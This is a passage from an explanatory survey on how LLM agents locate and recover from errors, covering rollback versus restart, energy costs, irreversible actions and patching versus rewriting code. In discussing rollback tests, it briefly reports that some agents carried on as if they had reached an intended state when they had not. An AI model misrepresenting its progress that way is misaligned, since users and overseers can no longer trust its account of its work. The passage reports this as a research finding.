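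The first two rows differ only in location, and the later location did worse. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of location, because only that method told the agents what had gone wrong, and this advice may account for much of the gain. In 71% of the runs, the failure that annotators marked came after only two or three recorded events, so restarting there would be almost the same as starting over.

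*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether six computer-use agents could recover from 2,250 states taken from failed runs. The agents recovered from 102 without help, 145 when told that there was an error, and 226 when also told where it was. Adding the location helped more than the warning alone, but even with both, the agents recovered from only about a tenth of the states.

None of these experiments restarted the same runs from points equally far before and after the error while keeping the advice the same. That comparison would directly measure how much worse a late restart is than an early one.

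### What a restart costs

The more work an agent has done, the more it has to repeat if it starts over. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for tool failures, where the program can identify exactly which turn failed. When the failure came late, repeating only that turn used 20.2% less energy per successful goal than restarting the task. For early failures, the saving was too small to distinguish from the variation between tasks.

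The better repair can also depend on how far into a run the error occurs. Lim and colleagues compared the benefit of returning to just before the error with the benefit of leaving the error in place and supplying a good next action instead of a bad one. For errors after at most three steps, going back added 8.8 points and the good action added nothing. For errors after seven or more steps, going back added 3.4 points and the good action added 5.9. A program that always rewinds may therefore do unnecessary work on late errors that one corrective action could fix.

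*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes an agent system that makes a similar distinction. If an action fails only because the agent skipped a preparation, such as moving to the right place, the agent does the preparation and carries on. When the whole approach has stopped making progress, the system rewinds. It uses a reviewing model to identify a narrow range of restore points, all early enough to remove the mistake.

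### When backing up fails

Rolling back to an earlier step removes text from a written solution, but it doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent restored to an earlier point may word its request slightly differently, so that the outside service treats it as new and pays twice. Blaming a step before the real error can then do more damage than blaming one after it, because the agent reruns more steps and each may repeat such an action. The program should record the actions it can't undo and, on a retry, reuse their results instead of performing the actions again.

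*AgentRewind* (2026) undoes reversible actions by restoring an agent's working files and conversation together, so that the two still match. Without such a tool, the agent has to undo its own actions, and most agents are poor at it. In Bang and colleagues' tests, EvoCUA-32B returned to an earlier state less than 1% of the time when it wasn't told to. Telling the agents to go back raised success by 17.9 points on average. But when the researchers added this kind of recovery to full tasks, EvoCUA-32B's success fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. Some agents carried on as if they had reached the intended state when they hadn't.

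Several independent errors cause a different problem. If a solution has unrelated errors at steps 3 and 12, a critic that names step 12 has found a real error, but backing up two steps from there leaves the error at step 3 in place. Correcting only the first error may not be enough, because a later, unavoidable fault can make a run fail even if the earlier step is fixed, as Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAFFLES*. A program that finds a second error after a repair should run the critic again on the whole output, including the part it kept.

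The rule also fails when the repair program patches one passage and keeps everything around it. An early miss is then as harmful as a late one, since both leave the error untouched. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested such patches on 177 faulty programs. Models either rewrote the lines that failing tests pointed to, rewrote an equally long piece of unrelated code, or wrote a new program without seeing the failed one. Rewriting the suspicious lines produced a working program in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 1.1% for rewriting unrelated code and 10.1% for starting over.

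A patch takes about 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a new program, but 16 attempts at patching repaired only 6.8% of the programs, fewer than a single fresh attempt did. In almost half of the patching attempts, the model rewrote the exact code it was meant to replace, presumably because the surrounding code implied it. Widening the patch from a typical one line to five made such repeats rare, but patching still did worse than starting afresh.

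A wrong location can be worse than none when the model relies on it. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real security flaws, three leading models repaired an average of 54.3 flaws when given the exact lines, 46.3 when given no lines and 42.7 when given inaccurate ones. Agents that can search the code seem to depend less on the location. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) analysed 16,248 repair runs and found that more accurate locations did not consistently lead to more repairs, although they could reduce the tokens used for repair by up to 39.2%.
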